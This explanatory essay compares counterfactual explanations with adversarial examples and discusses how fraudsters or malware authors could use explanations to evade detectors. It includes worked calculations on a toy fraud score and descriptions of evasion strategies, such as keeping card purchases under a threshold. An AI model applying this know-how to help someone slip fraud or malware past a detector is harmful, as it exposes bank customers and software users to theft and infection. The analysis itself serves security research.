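# Counterfactual explanations and the evasion of malware and fraud detectors

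## What are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would have changed the classifier's verdict. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that they would have got the loan if their yearly income had been £15,000 higher. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier give a wrong verdict. Counterfactual explanations come from a debate about what institutions owe to people they judge by computer, while adversarial examples come from research into how classifiers fail. Both involve small changes that flip a verdict, and solving much the same optimisation problem produces either.

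That resemblance is a problem for detectors, which are classifiers that flag files, transactions or accounts as malicious or clear them. Antivirus companies and banks use detectors to protect their customers, but some of the people whose files and payments are checked are criminals who want to know what to change to avoid being flagged.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

A detector first turns a file or a payment into a list of numbers, called features. It combines the features into a single score, using a formula learned from past cases. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector flags the case. Otherwise it clears the case.

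Drebin, a detector for Android apps, is simple enough to follow by hand. As *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes it, Drebin notes which features an app has, adds up the weights it has learned for them, and calls the app malware if the total is zero or more. Take an invented app with three features, weighted 0.8, 0.5 and −0.9. The total is 0.4, so Drebin flags it. Without the feature worth 0.5 the total would be −0.1, and Drebin would clear it. The inputs at which the verdict switches make up the decision boundary, which in Drebin's case lies where the total is exactly zero. (Dropping the feature worth 0.8 would also have worked, so this app already has two counterfactual explanations of the same length.)

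Detectors in commercial use are harder to follow. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day. It combines 250 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, and uses 87 features, including the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home region, and the spending on the card over the past hour, day and week. About 0.08% of the payments are fraudulent. On test data, the detector caught 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent.

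The other 29% were false positives, benign cases that the detector flagged. If those rates hold in daily use, the bank wrongly flags about 1,100 payments a day. Most flagged payments are still fraud, which matters when someone asks for an explanation of one.

Counting false positives requires knowing the true label of each case, meaning whether it is actually malicious or benign. This is hard to establish for software. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, assembled 3.2 million files for training and testing malware detectors and labeled them using the verdicts of about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. Their collection includes 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but enough products later flagged to count as malicious,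 although the files themselves had not changed.

The same dataset represents each file as a list of 2,568 numbers that a malware detector can use. They record properties such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains certain text patterns, and whether its author signed it with a certificate they made themselves. These lists form the feature space. The problem space contains the actual files or, for a bank, the actual payments.

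Converting a file to numbers is routine, but Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that for software there is typically no way to reverse the conversion. Different programs can share one list of numbers, and some lists match no program. So a change that is easy to state in feature space, such as making the bytes look a little less random, doesn't show how to edit the program or whether it would still run afterwards. This limits an honest programmer who wants to follow an explanation as much as it limits an attacker.

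### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form of explanation during a debate over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Many commentators also doubted that anyone could explain a complex model to a layperson. Even the small neural network that Wachter and her co-authors trained to predict law students' grades had 941 adjustable weights.

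"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes explaining a model's decisions without describing its internal workings. Each explanation has two parts. The first gives the score and the values of the variables it depended on. The second gives other values for those variables that would have produced a different score, with everything else held constant. In the paper's standard example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan that the lender would have granted at £45,000. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible, an idea taken from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world". The paper adds that several different explanations may help a person more than the single closest one, since the smallest change in the variables may be one she cannot make.

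Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one next time. Only the third purpose involves advice, and an explanation can serve the first two without it. For example, an applicant who learns that her income decided the matter can check whether the lender had the right figure, and if it was wrong, she can contest the decision without changing anything about her life.

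Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, note that a counterfactual explanation works as advice only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant returns. They also report a distinction between a counterfactual explanation and recourse, which is a way for a person to get an unfavourable verdict reversed. The original definition of a counterfactual explanation allowed impossible changes, such as becoming ten years younger, whereas recourse has to consist of things the person can do. Later methods include that requirement, and the two terms have become closer in meaning.

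People may also read more into a counterfactual explanation than it contains. The applicant in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) assumes that the bank's counterfactual will still hold when she is two years older. She might also assume that earning more than the stated income can only help. Either assumption can be wrong for a complex model, because the explanation describes a single point on the other side of the decision boundary and gives no information about the points around it.

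### Adversarial examples and evasion

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the closest picture that the network would put in a different category. For every network and every picture they tried, they found one that a person could hardly tell from the original. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every picture as an ostrich.

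Tiny changes computed for a particular network did more damage than much larger random ones. On handwritten digits, the computed changes reduced the network's accuracy to zero. With random noise more than ten times as strong, the classifier still got about half the digits right, though people could barely read them. The computed changes also fooled other models, which misread between 2% and 87% of the altered digits, depending on which model the changes were designed for and which was tested. An attacker without access to a detector might therefore develop evasions on a substitute model.

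The model's new labels for these altered pictures are errors because the true labels have not changed. A photograph of a bus with a few slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a bus. With other kinds of data, it is less obvious whether a change leaves the true label the same, and researchers disagree on whether a changed input is still an adversarial example when its new classification is correct.

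*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples. That is fair for neural networks, but spammers had already been doing something similar for years. Early spam filters scored emails by their words, so spammers added innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. Changing a malicious input so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless is called evasion.

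*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a formal game between a classifier and an adversary, and lists fraud and intrusion detection among its applications. When the adversary is a spammer, each change to a feature of an email has a cost. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost altered version that the filter classifies as innocent, and sends it only if the cost is lower than the gain from getting through. This limits how much the spammer can change, because an email that no longer sells anything is worthless to them.

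The minimum cost camouflage looks much like a counterfactual explanation if the spammer is replaced with an applicant. The two differ because Dalvi and colleagues assume that only the spammer, and never an innocent sender, changes emails in response to the classifier.

### A flagged program and a blocked payment

But innocent people do change things. Roderick MacKenzie, an engineer at Durham University, distributes a scientific simulation program that researchers have used in hundreds of publications. For over a decade he offered it as an unsigned Windows file with little trouble. He recounts in *What happens when Microsoft Defender flags your software* that he then signed the program with a certificate he had made himself, to make it look more professional. Within minutes his browser was reporting a virus, and Microsoft's systems were blocking even older versions that had been safe for years.

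He tried to fix the problem by uploading new versions, which made the site look even more suspicious. By his own account, it was reasonable for Microsoft's systems to treat his experiments as attempts to evade detection. He left the site alone for more than six weeks and then uploaded a new unsigned build, which went through.

No one gave MacKenzie a counterfactual explanation. Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ* tells developers who dispute a detection to submit the file and wait for a determination, and to use a contact form if they are still unsatisfied. He had to work out the cause himself, and his account is partly guesswork because Defender also uses a file's reputation and how it behaves in a test environment. A counterfactual explanation, such as "Defender would have cleared this file without the home-made certificate", might have spared him the trouble.

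He also redesigned the program, which used to copy a large set of data files as soon as it started. That can look alarming to an automated system, so he made the program wait until the user asks for something and delayed its network connections. He advises other developers to show Microsoft's systems "the most boring behaviour you can", which is sensible advice that a malware author could follow exactly.

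A bank's customer is in a similar position when she buys a camera on holiday and the bank blocks the payment as fraud. Mestre and colleagues propose giving such customers a counterfactual explanation if they dispute the block. Their sample explanation is, in effect, that the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and at a merchant in the customer's home country. The customer can then see why the payment was blocked and tell the bank that she is abroad.

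### Who receives the explanation

Mestre and colleagues intend the same sentence for the bank's own analysts, who review flagged payments and decide which blocks to lift. Money-laundering investigators routinely ask what would make a case clearly benign or clearly suspicious, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026). *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents counterfactual explanations of network attacks as a source of countermeasures for defenders.

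A third possible recipient is a thief with a stolen card, posing as the cardholder in the dispute. The thief can read the sentence about the camera as an instruction to keep purchases under £120 and buy from shops in the cardholder's country. The instruction may not work for the next payment, which will differ in other features, such as the amount spent in the past hour. But all three recipients would get the same wording, and the bank cannot always tell the thief from the customer, which is why it needs the detector.

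Authors who recommend counterfactual explanations for fraud detection do not always discuss at length what a fraudster could learn from them. Mestre and colleagues rate explanation methods on seven properties, none of which measures this, and give counterfactuals full marks for being easy to understand and act on. In an ordinary illustration of the technique, *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) offers changes that might get a fraudulent transaction labelled as non-fraudulent.

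### An early warning

Wachter and colleagues raised the possibility of abuse at the start. They acknowledged that companies keep their models secret partly to stop people from gaming them, and argued that counterfactual explanations were less likely to enable gaming than full disclosure of the model. This is a modest claim, since full disclosure would reveal everything about the model.

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, were more worried. They built a system that explained the decisions of two decision-tree models for credit scoring, and examined what the explanations revealed. One rejected applicant would have got the loan with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account or with one whose status the lender did not know. An applicant with £50 in savings would therefore do better not to disclose it. The explanation had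 exposed a flaw in the model, which is as useful to an applicant who wants to exploit it as it is to the lender's engineers.

Sokol and Flach's more general point was that counterfactual explanations leak information about the decision boundary. For a decision tree, the numbers in the explanation are the exact thresholds at which the tree splits. For a classifier that judges each case by its nearest known neighbours, they can be actual records from the training data. Longer explanations leak more, and one of theirs listed four conditions, each with its threshold. They asked how many explanations it would take to steal or game a model, and gave the FICO credit score, whose formula is a trade secret to prevent this, as a likely target. They did not attempt either attack, so their paper shows that explanations leak information but not how much an attacker could do with it.

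Credit scoring also involves mostly honest applicants, and the worst outcome for the lender is a bad loan. Malware authors and card thieves have stronger motives to cheat, and many make a living by evading detectors. Does explaining a malware or fraud verdict by the smallest change that would have reversed it show them how to avoid detection?

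## Do the two kinds of method compute the same thing?

The two kinds of method compute the same thing if they measure the size of a change in the same way and search among the same possible changes. Wachter and colleagues noted the overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations. They called the result of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters its classification, "a counterfactual by a different name", but added that this holds only under the right measure of distance.

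### The shared problem

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes down a single problem whose solution can be either one. Start with a case x, and look for a changed case x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

The first term is the distance between the original case and the changed one. The second term is a penalty for missing the desired verdict, where f(x′) is the detector's output for the changed case and y is the output the searcher wants. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. If λ is very small, leaving the case unchanged gives the lowest sum, so the verdict stays the same. If λ is very large, the search has to reach the desired verdict, and distance matters only for choosing among the changes that reach it.

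A bank explaining a decision and a thief planning a payment do the same calculation. That calculation does not include the true label, which Freiesleben uses to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples.

Some researchers already use one search to find both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way of training models on counterfactual explanations. The search for each counterfactual produces a series of intermediate inputs, and the method uses one that differs only slightly from the original as an adversarial example. This takes almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced that input.

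### A fraud score worked by hand

Two methods can both solve this problem and still give different answers, because each uses its own distance, penalty and λ. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares specific methods in detail, starting with a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

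Suppose a bank gives each account a fraud score of 2a + b − 4, where a is the number of recent transfers to new payees and b is the number of new devices that have logged in. The bank flags any account that scores above 0. An account with three such transfers and two new devices scores 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, so the bank flags it. What is the smallest change that would clear it?

In the form that Pawelczyk and colleagues analyse, Wachter's method makes this sum as small as possible:

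(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

Here s is the target score and ‖x′ − x‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. They put λ on the distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues put it on the penalty, so in this version a smaller λ means that the verdict matters more. For a linear score with weights w, the best change is

(s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

A linear score doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to w. Such movement only adds distance, so the best change has the form t·w, which changes the score by t‖w‖². Choosing t to minimize the squared gap between the new score and the target s, plus λ times the squared distance, gives t = (s − f(x)) / (‖w‖² + λ).

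For the flagged account, the weights are 2 and 1, so ‖w‖² is 5. With a target score of 0, the change is −4/(5 + λ) times (2, 1).

| λ | Change in (a, b) | Changed account | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (−0.80, −0.40) | (2.20, 1.60) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (−1.33, −0.67) | (1.67, 1.33) | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | (−1.57, −0.78) | (1.43, 1.22) | 0.08 |
| approaching 0 | (−1.60, −0.80) | (1.40, 1.20) | 0 |

With any λ above 0, the method stops short of the decision boundary, so the bank would still flag the account. As λ shrinks towards 0, the method's answer approaches a point on the boundary, which the bank would clear.

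(Readers may come across a different value. A preprint of the same paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), gives the best λ as ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which is an algebra slip. For this account it would be 1.25, leaving a score of 0.8. The published version has λ going to 0.)

DeepFool reaches the same point more directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure how easily small changes can fool a classifier. For a linear score, it takes the shortest path to the boundary, which is a change of −f(x)·w/‖w‖². For the account, that is −4/5 times (2, 1), or (−1.6, −0.8), the same change as in the last row of the table.

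*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the other attack in the comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack. It minimises the squared distance plus a constant c times a loss that falls to zero once the attack has succeeded. For a linear score with two possible verdicts, the attack moves the account by −c times (2, 1), but no further than the boundary. With c = 0.8, the change is again (−1.6, −0.8). A smaller c leaves the account short of the boundary. A larger c gives the same change, because the loss is already zero at the boundary and going further would only add distance.

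The attack's own search would find that value of c, so the methods' agreement doesn't depend on choosing it by hand. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a software library of attacks, describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as looking for the smallest c that brings the loss to zero, which is 0.8 for this account.

### Choosing a distance

The answer is impossible in practice because it requires 1.4 transfers. The formulas let a and b take any value, but in a real account both are whole numbers.

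An account with one transfer and two devices also scores 0. This lowers a from 3 to 1 and leaves b unchanged, a distance of 2 instead of 1.79. It is the closest account with whole numbers that the bank would clear, and it gives a much better explanation: "We would not have flagged your account if you had made two fewer transfers to new payees." Rounding the first answer down gives one transfer and one device, which also clears the account, but the customer would not need to give up a device.

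Wachter and colleagues recommended a distance that favours explanations like this. It adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them, so the change of (−1.6, −0.8) has a distance of 2.4, while dropping two transfers has a distance of 2. Removing a transfer lowers the score by two points and removing a device lowers it by only one, so removing devices instead of transfers always increases the distance. They also divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, so that a change of one unit counts for less in a feature that varies a lot.

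Wachter and colleagues' neural network for predicting law students' grades illustrates how much the distance can change the explanation of a single prediction. The network used each student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, a search using plain squared distance changed race from 0 to −1, a meaningless value. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search raised the student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When they then adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies, the grade average rose only to 2.9, but the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1.

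Attackers can choose among the same distances as explainers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool also works with other distances, including the one that adds up the changes. An attacker can therefore favour a large change to one feature over small changes to several. Freiesleben likewise argues that the distance depends on what the user wants and can't distinguish an explanation from an attack.

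Features that can't change are also easy to handle. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest calculating the slope of the score using only the features that can change. If the customer can't give up either device, only the weight of 2 remains, and the formula gives −4/4 times 2, or two fewer transfers, the same answer as before. An attack under the same restriction would also give that answer. The methods give different answers if they work under different restrictions, which is likely in practice because a customer and a criminal can't make the same changes.

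Explainers and attackers may also want to stop at different distances from the boundary. Freiesleben points out that a counterfactual explanation must be as close as possible to the original case, because any unnecessary change will look like a reason for the verdict. He imagines a loan applicant who receives a counterfactual that is not quite the closest and also changes her gender. She would conclude that her gender had counted against her, even if the model had ignored it. An attacker doesn't need to avoid unnecessary changes and may prefer to go further, since adversarial examples well past the boundary tend to work better on other models. Wachter's method needs only a different target score to do this. With s = −1, the formula moves the account to one transfer and one device, which leaves a margin of safety.

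### When the settings differ

Wachter's method and DeepFool give different answers unless λ is close to 0. For the fraud score with λ = 1, Wachter's method stops 0.30 short of DeepFool's point, which is 1.79 from the starting point. The gap would be only a quarter as large for an account with an initial score of 1. Explanations and attacks are therefore most alike for cases that the detector only just flags.

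Pawelczyk and colleagues proved general upper bounds on these gaps, one for each attack. The bounds also shrink as the original score gets closer to the target, but they can be very loose. For the account at λ = 1, the DeepFool bound allows a gap of up to 7.2. As λ shrinks, this bound grows without limit, although the real gap disappears. They found no violations of the bounds on real data, but this isn't very informative because the bounds are so loose. The formulas for the changes are much better evidence that the methods agree.

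### Searching among realistic cases

Another way to avoid answers like 1.4 transfers is to search only among cases that resemble real ones. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that Pawelczyk developed with other colleagues, does this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses each record into a short code and the other turns codes back into records. The method makes small random changes to a record's code, decodes the results and checks whether the detector classifies any of them differently. If no change within a certain radius works, it tries a larger radius. Because the decoder was trained on real records, its output should resemble one. For instance, if customers with many new payees usually have several new devices too, the decoder will tend to lower both numbers together.

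An attack called the natural adversarial example works in nearly the same way as C-CHVAE. It also searches over codes instead of changing the input directly, to make altered inputs look natural. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same pair of networks and C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed. The proof takes a few lines, since under those conditions the two problems differ only in notation.

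The two methods can give different answers even with the same objective, because both sample at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also showed that the distance between the two answers is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeeded and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch the distance between two codes. If the searches succeeded at radii of 0.5 and 0.6 and the decoder at most doubled distances, the two answers would be at most 2.2 apart.

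The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that both methods use the same networks. The original attack used a different kind of generator, trained separately. An attacker outside the bank would also have to train a generator on whatever records they could get, and it might learn a different range of realistic customers than the bank's generator.

### How similar the answers are on real data

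Pawelczyk and colleagues ran all five methods on three public datasets. Adult describes 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants and the decision whether to release each one on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They then used each method to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones.

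To compare the results, they ranked the features by how each method changed them and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations. "Across families" compares methods that follow the slope of the score with methods that search over codes.

| Dataset and model | Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | Wachter and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | Across families |
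|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

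In every row, each counterfactual method had a correlation of 0.90 or more with at least one attack from its own family. Correlations across families were lower, sometimes much lower. For the logistic regression on German Credit, C-CHVAE's explanations had a correlation of 0.99 with the natural attack but only 0.52 and 0.57 with the other two. How a method searches seems to affect its output more than whether it was designed to explain the model or fool it.

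However, C-CHVAE and the natural attack shared an autoencoder in these experiments, which explains some of their agreement. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. The first and third rows of the fraud table above would have a rank correlation of 1, although one leaves the account with a score of 2 and the other moves it almost to the boundary.

It's also a little surprising that the correlations for logistic regression were only between 0.88 and 0.95. The score is linear, so according to the formulas, Wachter's method and both of its matching attacks should change the features in exactly the same proportions. One possible reason for the difference is that the software runs Wachter's method in many small steps instead of using the formula. It adjusts the step size for each feature separately, which can move the search off the direct route.

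None of the three datasets involves fraud or malware. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used the same straight-line distance for every method and let every feature change, including age. A lender wouldn't normally give an applicant an explanation that requires a lower age, so the explanations people receive may look less like attacks than these did.

For detectors, the reliance on linear scores is probably the bigger limitation. With a neural network, the formulas apply to a linear approximation of the score near the original case, which is less reliable the further away the boundary is. To deal with this, DeepFool moves to where the approximation puts the boundary, makes a new approximation there, and repeats this until the verdict flips. The survey of neural network safety calls this very effective in practice but notes that it doesn't guarantee the smallest change. The card-fraud detector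 at the European bank has no slope to follow, because the score from its 250 decision trees stays level until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps.

Drebin, the Android malware detector, has a linear score, but an app either has a given feature or doesn't. For the invented app from earlier, with features weighted 0.8, 0.5 and −0.9, the straight-line formula would remove 19% of the first feature and 12% of the second, and add 21% more of the third. These partial changes are impossible, so the result is useless to both the developer and the attacker.

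### The same link in logic

Thresholds and all-or-nothing features are easier to handle with logic. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) treat a classifier as a set of logical statements and prove a connection between explanations and adversarial examples that doesn't depend on gradients.

In their terms, an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the verdict, whatever values the other features take. For the fraud score, "three transfers to new payees" is an explanation of being flagged, because an account with three such transfers scores at least 2 however few devices it has. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different verdict, such as "one transfer and two devices".

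They prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. The argument is simple. If an explanation and a counterexample didn't contradict each other, some case could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two verdicts at once. It follows that anyone with the full list of explanations can work out all the counterexamples, by finding the minimal sets of values that contradict every explanation on the list. The same works in reverse. To get an adversarial example for a particular case, take the counterexample closest to it and fill in the remaining features from the original. (They define an adversarial example as the closest case with a different verdict, so it doesn't have to be an error.)

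A different style of explanation therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose the bank says only that three transfers to new payees were enough to flag the account, and not what would have cleared it. The customer then knows that clearing the account requires changing the number of those transfers. A counterfactual would also give the number to aim for, but this explanation still narrows the search considerably.

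Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the connection on a neural network that told handwritten fives from sixes. They made every pixel black or white and allowed only a small patch of the image to change. For one picture of a five, the patch had 20 pixels, and a single black pixel anywhere in it guaranteed that the network would classify the picture as a five. There were therefore 20 explanations of one pixel each. A counterexample had to contradict all of them, so the only one was the picture with all 20 pixels white, which the network classified as a six. The test was deliberately small because each step of the method can take a very long time, and a large model may have an enormous number of explanations.

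*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends this work to counterfactual explanations that hold for more than one case. Each explanation lists the features to change, their new values, and the features to leave alone, and it guarantees the new verdict whatever the values of the other features. In one example, a classifier with three yes-or-no features returns yes if the first two are both present or if the third is present. For a case with only the first feature, one explanation is to add the second and keep the first, and the third doesn't matter. Another is to add the third.

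They prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same whether someone wants this broad guarantee or just one case with a different verdict. An attacker needs only one such case to get a single payment through, but the guarantee is a valuable addition. The thief with the stolen card couldn't tell whether a fix for one payment would work on the next, and an explanation with this guarantee would list the differences that don't matter. In tests on ensembles of decision trees, an average of 58% of the features could take any value.

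The tests covered 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, one of which consists of spam and legitimate emails. On the tree ensembles, these explanations changed two features on average, while a version of Wachter's method changed about 21. The two methods have different goals, since Wachter's is designed to keep the total change small regardless of how many features change. Still, an explanation that lists 21 changes isn't much use to a customer, and it might not help a criminal much either.

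### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Finding the smallest change takes one line of arithmetic for a linear score, but it can be extremely slow for many other models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, which mostly concern models with yes-or-no features. For the problems it lists as hard, nobody knows an algorithm that always finishes in a time that grows reasonably slowly with the size of the problem, and researchers generally believe that none exists.

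The problem is easy for single linear classifiers and single decision trees. With Drebin, for example, a program could rank the possible changes to an app's features by how much each lowers the total, then make them in that order until the total falls below zero. The problem is hard for neural networks and ensembles of trees. For classifiers that compare a case with its nearest known neighbours, the difficulty can depend on how distance is measured. If the features are continuous, the problem is easy with straight-line distance and hard with the distance that adds up the changes.

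When an exact answer is out of reach, the natural fallback is one that's nearly as good. But this can be hard to guarantee as well. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result that, for neural networks, no efficient algorithm can promise a change within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons, that means the algorithm could return a change about seven times as large as necessary. They prove something much stronger for the combined sum of distance and penalty that Wachter's method minimises. If the features are yes-or-no, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, for ensembles of trees and for nearest-neighbour classifiers. (Like most results of this kind, both assume that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems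 with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm.)

These statements are about the worst case, and many real models are much easier. In tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, finding one guaranteed explanation for a tree ensemble took about two seconds on average, and every attempt succeeded. Listing all the closest counterfactuals was far slower. It hit a five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases, and the other cases had between one and 17,697 closest counterfactuals each. The ensembles were fairly small, with 50 trees for each possible verdict. Artelt and colleagues say that the difficulty for continuous features, such as the amount of a payment, is still largely unexplored.

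This difficulty does not reliably protect a detector. An attacker can settle for a change that is larger than the minimum but still easy enough to be worth making, and the usual shortcuts often find one. The bank's explainer uses similar shortcuts but can run them on the real model, while an attacker usually has to guess at the model from outside. If the search is slow or expensive, a bank that runs it and sends out the answer does that work for the attacker.

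## Is it still an adversarial example if the new verdict is correct?

Suppose the owner of the flagged bank account makes two fewer transfers to new payees the next month, and the fraud score drops far enough for the bank to clear the account. Clearing it is a mistake if the owner is moving stolen money, but correct if the owner is honest. The calculation behind the change is the same in both cases. Some researchers define adversarial examples by that calculation, which would include both cases, while others require the new verdict to be wrong.

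### The case for treating them as the same thing

Wachter and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as counterfactuals, but thought that most of them would make bad explanations, because attacks on image classifiers usmake tiny changes to a great many pixels and nobody can learn much from a list of those. They added that the altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the range of real pictures. They considered it at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as to stay close to the original case.

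Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agreed that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but rejected both reasons for distinguishing them. Other researchers had built an attack that made a network misclassify most pictures by changing a single pixel. Such a change is about as short as possible, yet it explains nothing. Adversarial examples also don't have to come from impossible worlds, since altered pictures have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

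They answer that the features have to mean something to the person receiving the explanation. Income means something to a loan applicant, while the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a network classified a picture as a building. This difference doesn't appear in the mathematics, because the classifier receives a list of numbers in both cases.

This test gives odd results for detectors. How random a file's bytes look, for example, means little to most people but a lot to a malware writer, so the same change would be an explanation for one reader and not for another. The features in "under £120 and in the cardholder's home country" are meaningful to a card thief, but the advice might still get a stolen card past the detector. Browne and Swift explain well what makes a counterfactual useful as an explanation, but the same counterfactual can also be useful as an attack.

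### A definition that depends on the true label

Freiesleben argues that a case is an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it, whereas the model's verdict on a counterfactual may be right or wrong. His definitions start from a model f, an original case x and a distance measure d.

- An alternative to x is any case x′ that gets a different verdict, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A counterfactual is an alternative for which d(x′, x) is as small as possible.
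- An adversarial is an alternative with d(x′, x) < ε, for some chosen limit ε, whose verdict differs from its true label.

(He keeps the terms "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" for the forms in which people or systems receive these inputs, such as a sentence or a picture.)

The flagged account had three transfers to new payees and two new devices. With ε set at 2.5 and only whole numbers allowed, the bank would clear three accounts within the limit. They have one transfer and two devices, one transfer and one device, or two transfers and no devices. Only the first is a counterfactual, because it is the closest to the flagged account. Any of the three is an adversarial example if the person behind it is a fraudster. The first account is then both, and the explanation the bank sends out also describes an attack.

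Freiesleben treats closeness to the original input as a less important difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples than misclassification. A change slightly larger than necessary may still explain something, but an input the model classifies correctly is of no use to an attacker.

His main argument is a thought experiment about a perfect classifier, which gives the right answer for every input that has one. A search for the smallest change that flips its verdict on a picture of a 3 would still find something, perhaps a 9 that looks a lot like the original. This is a good counterfactual, but the classifier is right to call it a 9. No altered picture could fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, and the two can't be the same thing.

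Someone who defines adversarial examples by the calculation could reply that the 9 is one, and that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. That reply is awkward for Browne and Swift, because they introduce adversarial examples as inputs that make a network misclassify, but then leave misclassification out of their equation.

Security researchers had already run into the same problem. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use, which compare the new verdict with different things:

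| Definition | An attack succeeds if the new verdict differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the old verdict |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of the original input |
| Error region | the true label of the changed input |

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, which matches Freiesleben's requirement that the new verdict be wrong. The choice of definition can matter a lot. Suppose a rule answers yes only if ten yes-or-no features are all present, and this rule is always right. By a formula that Diochnos and colleagues proved, flipping its verdict on a random input takes about five changes on average. The prediction-change definition counts any flipped verdict as a successful attack, so those changes are enough. Under the error-region definition, no number of changes is enough, because the rule never makes a mistake.

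The three definitions agree if the model was right about the original input and small changes never alter the true label. Both are reasonable assumptions for pictures but not for detectors. Fraud detectors flag some legitimate payments by mistake, and deleting a few lines of code can turn a harmful program into a harmless one.

### Purpose, presentation and the number of features

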